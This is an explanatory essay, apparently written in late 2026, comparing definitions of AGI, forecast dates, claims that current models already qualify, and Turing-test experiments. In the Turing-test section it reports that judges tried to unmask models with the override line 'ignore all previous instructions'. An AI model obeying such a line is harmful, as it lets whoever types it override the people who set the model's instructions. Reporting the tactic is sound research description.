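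In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid full of traps, collecting keys to open doors. Points are rare, so a program that learns from its score gets little sign of whether it is making progress. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could identify what to do, such as fetching the key, but consistently failed to do it. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so this result is poor evidence about models in late 2026.

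Specialised programs do much better, but not well enough. In *TopoExplore* (2026), two search methods reached the last of the 24 rooms in about 60% of runs. The median successful run took 42 or 43 million frames. The question allows 100 hours, which is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames per second, so a typical successful run took about twice as long as allowed. Neither program can hold a conversation, and one of them, Go-Explore, in its original form returns to promising places by restoring saved game states, which a player with ordinary controls can't do.

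Metaculus still listed the question as open in October 2026. It resolves if someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, or if a developer credibly states that its system can meet them. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote. No developer seems to have made a claim that Metaculus accepted. That could be because no system is good enough, or because AI companies have little reason to test their systems on a game from 1984.

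The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges rule later. This may help explain why the October forecast, oddly, puts a 25% chance on dates before September 23, 2026. Some forecasters may think a qualifying system already exists but nobody has yet shown that it qualifies, though others may not have updated their forecasts.

### A robot and a longer conversation

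A second Metaculus question, by Matthew Barnett, drops "weakly" and asks about the first general AI system. Its requirements are:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which people can also send images and audio
- robotic skill good enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions
- at least 75% on every subject in a large set of exam questions that Hendrycks helped to create, and an average of at least 90%
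- at least 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only the system's first answer

The rule for the exam questions sets both a required average and a minimum for every subject, which suits systems that are much better at some subjects than others. But with a minimum for every subject, enough errors in the answer key for one subject could keep even a perfect system below 75%.

This question is much harder than Aguirre's, mainly because it requires a robot, but a machine that passed it wouldn't necessarily pass his. It could build the model Ferrari and pass the long Turing test but still fail at the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which Aguirre's question includes. Barnett later called his own criteria out of date and wrote a new question based only on a long Turing test.

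### From Nano AGI to Impossible AGI

In 2022, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong tried to reduce the confusion by giving each definition its own name. The list has 18 definitions, including both Metaculus questions. These are some of the others:

| Name | What a system must do |
|---|---|
| Nano AGI | Beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test from the internet that wasn't in its training data |
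| Weak Turing AGI | Pass a ten-minute Turing test with randomly chosen Americans as judges |
| Truck AGI | Drive a truck from the East Coast of America to the West Coast |
| Book AGI | Write a New York Times bestseller from a prompt of one paragraph or less |
| Lisy-Dusanian AGI | Replace more than half of all the jobs humans can do |
| Hyperhuman AGI | Do anything on a computer that any human can do |
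| Impossible AGI | Nothing would count, because no silicon-based intelligence is ever general enough |

The list is ordered only roughly from weak to strict. Truck AGI and Book AGI, for example, have almost nothing to do with each other. Even a single entry can be ambiguous. One commenter claimed he could do more than half of all human jobs with about three weeks' training for each, because many people are cashiers or assembly line workers. Another replied that this might be true of half of all workers but probably not of half of all occupations.

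The writer's main point was that people can expect exactly the same machines over the next ten years and still disagree about the date of AGI, because they define it differently. Some people say that AGI will never exist, because even a machine that did everything a human can wouldn't be truly intelligent. Others said in 2022 that it had already arrived with Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari games, chat and control a robot arm.

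One reply to the list was that new definitions add to the old ones instead of replacing them. That is what has happened since.

### The dates

Two large surveys used broader definitions than Metaculus. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the median dates.

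In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI in the survey, a system has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

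| Definition | Who answered | When | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | About 1,800 forecasters | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Some of 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Some of the same 2,778 | 2023 | 2116 |
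| 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | Experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

The medians are almost 90 years apart. Stricter definitions tend to have later dates, but the definitions explain less of the spread than the table suggests.

### How much of the spread is definition?

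The Metaculus questions give the cleanest comparison, because they are on the same site and attract similar people. In October 2026 the medians were about three years apart. That is a rough estimate of how much later forecasters expect AGI if the definition adds a robot and a longer Turing test. It isn't a stable one, as older copies of the forecasts show:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
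|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2042 | | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The two earliest figures come from The Decoder, and the others from Metaculus. The date for weakly general AI moved nearly 17 years in about a year, although the four tests stayed essentially the same. That shift is several times the gap between the dates for the two definitions. January 2026 then passed without a resolution, and by June the forecast was two and a half years later than in 2023. New information, and perhaps new forecasters, changed the dates more than the choice of question did.

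A stricter definition can't explain the 69 years between AI Impacts' two dates. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the later date reflects the time businesses need to put the machines to work, but AI Impacts told the researchers it surveyed to consider what would be feasible in both cases, not what employers would adopt. They were probably reacting to the wording. "Every occupation" may make people think of surgeons and plumbers, and of everything that could go wrong, while "every task" is abstract.

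Even with the same definition, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave some people a probability and asked for the year, and others a year and asked for the probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that framing effects of this kind can move a date by 10 to 15 years, though in principle both questions ask for the same forecast. The year of the survey matters about as much. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, so a survey from 2023 is a poor guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

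The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes them look earlier than they otherwise would. AGI counts as having arrived if most of the panel would agree that it exists, and the median respondent put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. Suppose an expert gives that 80% chance and a median date of 2050 if AGI does arrive before 2100. This expert thinks there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens in about 2062 if the expert spreads the remaining half of the conditional probability evenly between 2050 and 2100. The condition alone would make this expert's date about 12 years earlier.

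Dates also vary from forecaster to forecaster. In the institute's survey, experts and superforecasters used the same definition and their forecasts were only three years apart, but people within each group also disagreed. On Metaculus, the middle half of the forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. That range reflects both disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty, and it is more than twice as wide as the gap between the forecasts for the two questions.

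Forecasts from different groups can conflict. A third Metaculus question asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence will appear, and the median answer is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a general AI that can assemble a model car. Few individuals would deliberately forecast superintelligence before general AI, but medians don't have to add up like this, and only 357 people answered the third question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

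The hardest gap to explain is the one between Metaculus's 2030 for general AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. The institute's definition is stricter about skill, since it requires a very good professional in every desk occupation, but it doesn't require a robot. The institute also surveyed different people, several months earlier. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask the same people about several definitions, in the same format and on the same day. A commenter on the LessWrong list proposed nearly this in 2022, with a set of Metaculus questions that differed only in their definitions. Such questions would also show forecasters when their own dates were inconsistent. Forecasters would still disagree, because people with the same training, employer and data reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

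## Claims that existing models already qualify

Some people say AGI has already arrived. They have made this claim about models from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Few of them define AGI, but readers can usually infer which definition their claim requires.

### AGI through language

The best-known early claim comes from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay about ChatGPT and its rivals. They argue that these models were general in the topics they covered, the tasks they could do, the kinds of input they accepted, the languages they used and the new instructions they could follow. The last is the most important because a language model can attempt any task that someone can describe, while engineers build a narrow system for tasks they have in mind. For example, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites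 with the same number of letters, then ask the model for some.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, and told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. The novelist Robin Sloan dates AGI even earlier, to GPT-3. hpc.social's *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!* quotes his argument that developers had trained every earlier AI for one particular purpose.

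This definition requires a lot of breadth but little skill. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed more than that, writing that the models could "perform competently" at almost any information task that people can put into words and score. That wasn't true in 2023. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus 2023), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, gives counterexamples such as cross-examining a hostile witness and reading a whole book. Marcus's nine-year-old was also better than the models at multiplying five-digit numbers. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots that year and found them competent at only a few tasks.

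Marcus and Davis also point out that the World Wide Web became useful for far more than sharing scientific papers, yet nobody calls it AGI. This comparison is weaker, because people had to build each new use of the Web, while a language model can attempt a new task from a description. The comparison with ENIAC is also imperfect. ENIAC added reliably, but the chatbots of 2023 would attempt almost any task and often got it wrong.

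### "I know it when I see it"

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and the economist Tyler Cowen declared it AGI in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). He dismissed benchmarks, writing, "Maybe AGI is like porn" and "I know it when I see it." He suggested that readers ask o3 lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

His follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), clarifies what he meant. He thought o3 beat human experts at questions such as why David Burliuk's early paintings cost more than his late ones. He admitted that it made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, and he didn't mind if other people didn't call it AGI. His standard is roughly that a system must answer hard questions on almost any subject better than experts do. This demands more skill than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig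 require, but only at answering questions, which is one kind of work.

Marcus objected in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* that Cowen ignored every existing definition and never explained why o3 qualified when earlier models hadn't. He also cited a test in which o3 got only about 87% of its additions right. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3 on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, treats that 3% score as proof that Cowen was wrong. The score would prove this only if an AGI had to be able to solve that kind of puzzle, which Cowen never said. Because he gave no definition, no test result could confirm or refute his claim.

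Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), says he doesn't know whether o3 is AGI, given the problems of defining the term, but suggests calling it "Jagged AGI". He means that it is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that they often need expertise to know where to trust it.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, the journal *Nature* published the most careful case so far, a comment by four scholars at UC San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* set out the argument, which runs as follows:

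1. Human beings are the clearest example of general intelligence, so it can't require anything that ordinary people lack.
2. It consists of strong performance in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like brain or superintelligence.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from behaviour and conversation, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
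4. Language models now provide that evidence. They converse adequately, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. They haven't made revolutionary discoveries, but hardly any people have either.
5. Therefore, current models have general intelligence insofar as individual people do.

The first two steps are a good answer to anyone who thinks AGI must match Einstein. The fourth step is weaker. It rests partly on a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge talked to a person and a machine and had to pick the person, so a perfect imitation would have been chosen about 50% of the time. The higher score means that judges were looking for the wrong signs of which one was human.

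A bigger problem is how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Olympiad problems are a tiny share of those tasks, and the models of early 2026 were still bad at some things nearly everyone can do, such as getting better at a job over several months. Chen and colleagues would have to defend a scoring rule that lets a gold medal make up for such weaknesses.

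*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, objects that the argument that existing models qualify shifts from general intelligence to AGI. This risks switching definitions, since many people use "AGI" to mean something much stronger than general intelligence in the everyday sense.

Chen and colleagues also answer several standard objections. The replies in the last column come from people who commented on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site:

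| Objection to calling models intelligent | Answer from Chen and colleagues | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| They make things up | People have false memories and biases too | A philosophy professor can say roughly which of their own answers are shaky |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Some of the tasks humans do involve controlling a body, so the definition should cover them |
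| They don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi only answered questions | General intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year | The gap is so large that the child is probably doing something different |

The answer about chess applies only to skills that someone already has. If both masters took up a new game, the fast learner would soon be ahead, and that difference is what Chollet means by intelligence.

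### Is it real intelligence or an imitation?

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the approach of defining intelligence by what a system can do. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he argues that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are just the ones that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because it counts a good imitation of intelligence as the real thing, much as defining gold as a yellow metal would count pyrite as gold. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He says computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, and he thinks AI will never be intelligent, however well it imitates intelligence.

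The charge of circularity is easy to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues list the abilities they test, so their definition doesn't depend on the word "cognitive". The comparison with magic is harder to answer, but it assumes what Feser needs to show. We know that sleight of hand can't produce real magic, but nobody has explained how brains produce understanding, so it is much less clear that computers can't produce it. For some activities, such as addition, a good enough imitation is the real thing, since a calculator that only "imitated" adding would still get the right sum.

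The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a simpler objection on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any test taken by keyboard without being intelligent. The table would have to be absurdly large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. He is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But no real machine can be such a table, so we still have to ask what cleverer method a machine is using when it answers well.

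These disputes matter more for whether machines have minds than for definitions of AGI based on what machines can do. One of Feser's commenters points out that a machine that could do every job would have the same consequences whether or not it was "really" intelligent.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object on grounds of performance. They argue that benchmarks test separate skills in tidy conditions, while AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar ones. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. This is good evidence that a system can match people on a test and still fail them elsewhere.

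Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023, now out of date, to show how few workplace tasks AI could do reliably. They also find AI's small economic effect hard to reconcile with AGI, but when Cowen declared o3 to be AGI, he said people would take a long time to learn to use it.

### Investors and executives

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, announced in January that AGI was "here, now". Sequoia Capital's *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out", which requires some knowledge, reasoning and the ability to keep trying until something works. In its example, a company's founder asks an agent to find someone for a job. The agent first searches by job title, but titles don't show who is good at the work, so it switches to conference talks and social media. It then rules out people who have just moved and drafts an email to the best candidate. The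 whole task takes 31 minutes.

This usefully describes what changed when AI systems began to work for longer without help. As a definition, it doesn't specify which things a system must figure out, or how often. Children and crows can also figure things out. The essay acknowledges that agents still fail, sometimes by confidently taking the wrong approach, and estimates that they work reliably for about half an hour. It also cautions that its authors are investors with no authority to propose a technical definition.

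In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, Fridman had suggested defining AGI as an AI that could start and run a company worth more than $1 billion. Huang's answer depended on the company not having to last: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He conceded that AI systems would struggle to build and sustain a company like Nvidia.

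A company can be worth a billion dollars for a week because of luck or hype, so passing this test is weak evidence of general ability. Mustafa Suleyman, another AI executive, had already proposed a similar test with a lower target, in which a system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, whose own standard for AGI is low, thought it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist".

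In September, after OpenAI released Astra, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". If he already thought in March that AGI existed, he had presumably changed his definition since, but he didn't give the new one.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a little more cautious. He said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might later decide "it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). AGI Society reports that he went further in an interview, saying he personally thought "we're there". Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* adds that he acknowledged the competing definitions and emphasised how a system behaves and whether it can learn and adapt. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no such claim in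 its launch materials.

### What testers have measured in Astra

AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Some of the results are for Astra itself, but for others there is only evidence from earlier models:

| Test | What a system has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
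| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer hard academic questions | 57.2% |
| Turing test | Converse like a person | Earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain | Earlier GPT models only |

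Diario TI reports that the society found no comparable tests for some abilities and concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI. Astra could still be AGI, since it might pass some of the tests nobody has given it.

The society also warns against crediting Astra with other models' work. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and verify it. Other mathematicians still have to check the proof.

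The consultancy Forrester classifies Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is unreliable and that it needs close supervision.

### Two scores on one test

Brockman emphasized Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The benchmark puts a system in a small game-like world without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve essentially all of these worlds, so the test is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than an exam is.

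Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the provider adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the standard one is the same for every company's models. It lets the model keep notes of its own choosing, according to Diario TI, so Business Standard overstates the limits when it describes the harness as stripping out the model's memory after every move. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long sessions so that they still fit in the model's context window.

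The standard score is better for comparing Astra with rival models because they all face the same conditions. The higher score is arguably a fairer measure of what Astra can do, since human players also remember their reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average.

Even so, ARC Prize said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The worlds in its test are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike an office or a kitchen. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence, and that he was sure an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't. ARC Prize's caveat predates Astra. When o3 did well on an earlier version of the test in 2024, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown noted that its creators had always been clear that beating it wouldn't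 imply AGI, as *o3 oh my* records.

### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus responded to Huang's September claim by pointing to a bet he had made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, which fall roughly into three groups:

| Who can usually do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Most adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
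| Trained people | Write short biographies without making anything up; write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert; turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |
| Almost nobody | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize |

Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system must complete at least one of those to pass. Probably no human could complete eight of the tasks.

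Astra's results bear on a few of the tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests that it might learn new video games quickly, although commercial games are much bigger and messier. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task about proofs, but that task covers arbitrary proofs, not just one. None of the results in AGI Society's comparison shows that Astra can write a great novel.

### Who is moving the goalposts?

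Each side accuses the other of changing the definition to suit itself. Supporters of AI say that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser agrees that this used to happen, with researchers redrawing the boundary to keep machines and people apart after computers won at chess and Go. The Turing test is another example, since few people changed their minds when a model passed a version of it.

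Marcus's own lists have also changed somewhat. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a similar bet with five tasks, of which a system had to do only three. None required a prize. Four of the tasks are also on the list of ten, and the fifth was to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The newer list drops the cooking task, but a system can't pass it without producing a masterpiece or making a great discovery. However, Brundage agreed to the new terms, and a bet needs tasks that both sides find interesting.

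Changing a test after a machine passes it can be fair. Deep Blue's victory showed that chess was a bad test of general intelligence. Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that someone should amend a test if passing it isn't enough. Changing a test is unfair only when a critic accepts a definition, sees a machine meet it, and then demands something new without admitting the change.

The opposite charge is that companies lower the standard to claim success. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, warned at the start of 2026 that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually use a much less demanding definition than the ability to do any intellectual task a human can. He thought this misled people about how powerful AI was. He proposed a test in which a judge gives a system several days of work to do on a computer, and the system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

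Huang is the clearest case of someone with a financial interest in claiming AGI. His March definition was far weaker than the usual ones, and Nvidia benefits when people believe that AI is about to transform the economy. Nvidia expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from two generations of chips through 2027, according to Gulf News. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* notes that his September post followed "AGI has arrived" with the news that 400,000 more Nvidia processors were about to come online. OpenAI also had a financial stake in the term for years because of its contract with Microsoft.

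Commercial interest explains only some of the claims. Chen and colleagues are academics. Agüera y Arcas has used much the same definition since 2023, while Hassabis, who works for the same company, insists on a far stricter one. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't seem keen to claim AGI either. Information Age reports that he recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". There was never a single agreed standard, so a weak definition isn't necessarily a lowered one. Gubrud's original definition is stricter than Sequoia Capital's but looser than Hassabis's.

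The best protection against both kinds of goalpost-moving is to set the tasks and the pass mark before anyone knows the results. Marcus and Brundage's list of tasks has its oddities, but they did this, and they must settle their bet at the end of 2027.

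## What a drunk person at a bar can do

The lowest standard for AGI is informally called "what a drunk person at a bar can do", a phrase with no known author. A drunk person repeats stories, loses arguments and can't work out the tip. But they can still talk about football, divorce or the moon landings, understand a new joke and deal with a spilled drink, none of which a chess program can do. If a drunk person is still a general intelligence, a machine that can do the same things should count as one too.

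*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes much the same argument about the average person. A drunk person sets a lower standard still, below the unskilled but presumably sober adult in Google DeepMind's Emerging level. Goertzel once suggested a more demanding test, in which a machine has to get through college. Columbia Engineering's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* describes this as behaving like a student "minus the binge drinking".

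The fact that a drunk person is a general intelligence doesn't prove that a machine with the same abilities would be AGI. A sleeping person is also a general intelligence, but nobody would call a machine AGI because it could do everything a sleeping person can. We count sleepers and drunks as intelligent mainly because of what they can do when they are awake and sober. A better argument is that a person whose brain was always as impaired as a drunk's would still cope with far more kinds of situation than any chess program, and "general" is a reasonable word for that.

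"What a drunk person can do" could mean holding a loose conversation. It could also mean everything the person does that evening, including recognising a friend, lifting a glass, following a quarrel at the next table and finding the way home. Machines are much better at the conversation than at the rest.

### Turing's test and its easier versions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and has to decide which one is the machine.

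The test Turing described is harder than a chat at a bar, and many drunk people would do badly at it. In his examples, the judge asks for a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. The error may be deliberate, since Turing expected a good player to make mistakes on purpose. In another example, a judge asks a poet why a line mentions a summer's day and not a winter's day. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, note that Turing wanted the machine to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor".

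Programmers found they could make the test easier by giving the machine a character from whom judges expect less. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a man with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients identified them correctly 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When PARRY misunderstood a question, it changed the subject or expressed suspicion, which the psychiatrists could take for a symptom.

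MGonz, a program by Mark Humphrys of University College Dublin, was rude. In 1989 a stranger at an American university argued with it over a computer network for nearly an hour and a half. Insults hardly depend on what the other person has just said, so MGonz could keep arguing without following the conversation. But this wasn't a proper Turing test, because nobody had told the stranger that he might be talking to a machine.

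In 2014, Eugene Goostman, a chatbot presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London that it was human. The persona gave judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and poor English. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, because Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Turing meant this as a forecast and never said that fooling 30% of judges was a pass mark.

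A drunk character would be just as convenient for a programmer, since people expect drunks to lose the thread.

### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen have run a series of Turing tests on language models at UC San Diego. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used a public website, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a randomised experiment with five-minute conversations. In both, a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. In the 2026 study, first released as a preprint in March 2025, the judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time, as in Turing's game.

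| Published | The judge talks to | How often judges chose "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One partner | GPT-4 50%, ELIZA 22%, GPT-3.5 20%, real people 66% |
| 2024 | One partner | GPT-4 54%, ELIZA 22%, real people 67% |
| 2026 | A person and a machine | GPT-4.5 73%, Llama 3.1 56%, ELIZA 23%, GPT-4o 21% |

The figures for GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, are for versions with instructions to play a particular character.

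When a judge talks to only one partner, it is hard to say what counts as passing, because a judge who always answered "human" would pass everything. In the 2024 study, judges called real people human only 67% of the time. Jones told Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* that players expect the models to do well, so they start to suspect the humans. Judges correctly identified GPT-4 46% of the time, so a judge who met people and GPT-4 equally often would have been right about 56.5% of the time, a little better than chance.

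The version with two partners removes this problem, since the judge knows that exactly one of them is human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human trying to convince a judge. Judges saw both conversations side by side for up to five minutes, and the median round had eight messages.

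Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, cite the result that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. In a sense the judges could tell it apart from a person, because someone who always reversed their verdicts would have been right in 73% of those games.

The evidence for Llama is weaker. It won 65% of its games against Prolific participants but only 45% (49 of 108) against students. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because 45% isn't significantly below 50%. But with so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so the result doesn't show that students couldn't tell Llama from a person. They may have been able to spot it nearly two-thirds of the time.

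The models' results also depended heavily on the character they played. Jones and Bergen told the successful models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, a prompt they had chosen after trying five prompts on seven models. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and Llama 38%. The character is a milder version of Goostman's trick, because a shy young person can give short, vague answers without seeming odd. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

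Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another experiment with 15-minute games. It had 205 participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. They report that three systems in all reached at least 50%. Only two did so in the five-minute games, so the third must be GPT-5.

### What the judges asked

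Judges mostly treated the test like a conversation at a bar. In 61% of games they made small talk, for example about the other person's job or day, and in half they asked about feelings, opinions or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the writing, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed.

Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to hijack the model with lines like "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics made judges more accurate or good judges happened to use them. Questions about human experience, such as being in love, worked badly. This isn't surprising, since the models have trained on a huge amount of writing about love.

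Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA on the Turing test, although it has far more knowledge. A test on which they tie can't be measuring intelligence very well. Judges were often right when they decided a partner was human because it didn't know something any AI should know, so knowledge could even make a model easier to identify. Chollet complained to Communications of the ACM in 2024 that the test is about deceiving people. Bergen now says that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

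This also makes it a poor test of the bar standard, at least if the standard only requires loose conversation. A drunk person doesn't have to prove they are human. GPT-4o could chat about almost anything with anyone, so it would have met the standard even if everybody in the room knew it was a machine.

### People who aren't concentrating

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), the writer Sarah Constantin gave a different reason to be unimpressed by such conversations. OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs on any subject. Its paragraphs seemed fine when she skimmed them, but she found contradictions and nonsense when she read them carefully. She inferred that people who are skimming, or talking without concentrating, mostly rely on loose association, much as GPT-2 did. So a machine could match people who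 aren't concentrating without having the ability that makes people generally intelligent.

If Constantin is right, the drunk person is a bad comparison, because alcohol makes it harder to concentrate. But her title overstates the case, because a person who isn't concentrating can usually stop and think when something surprises them. Even a drunk person can do this a little, while GPT-2 couldn't do it at all.

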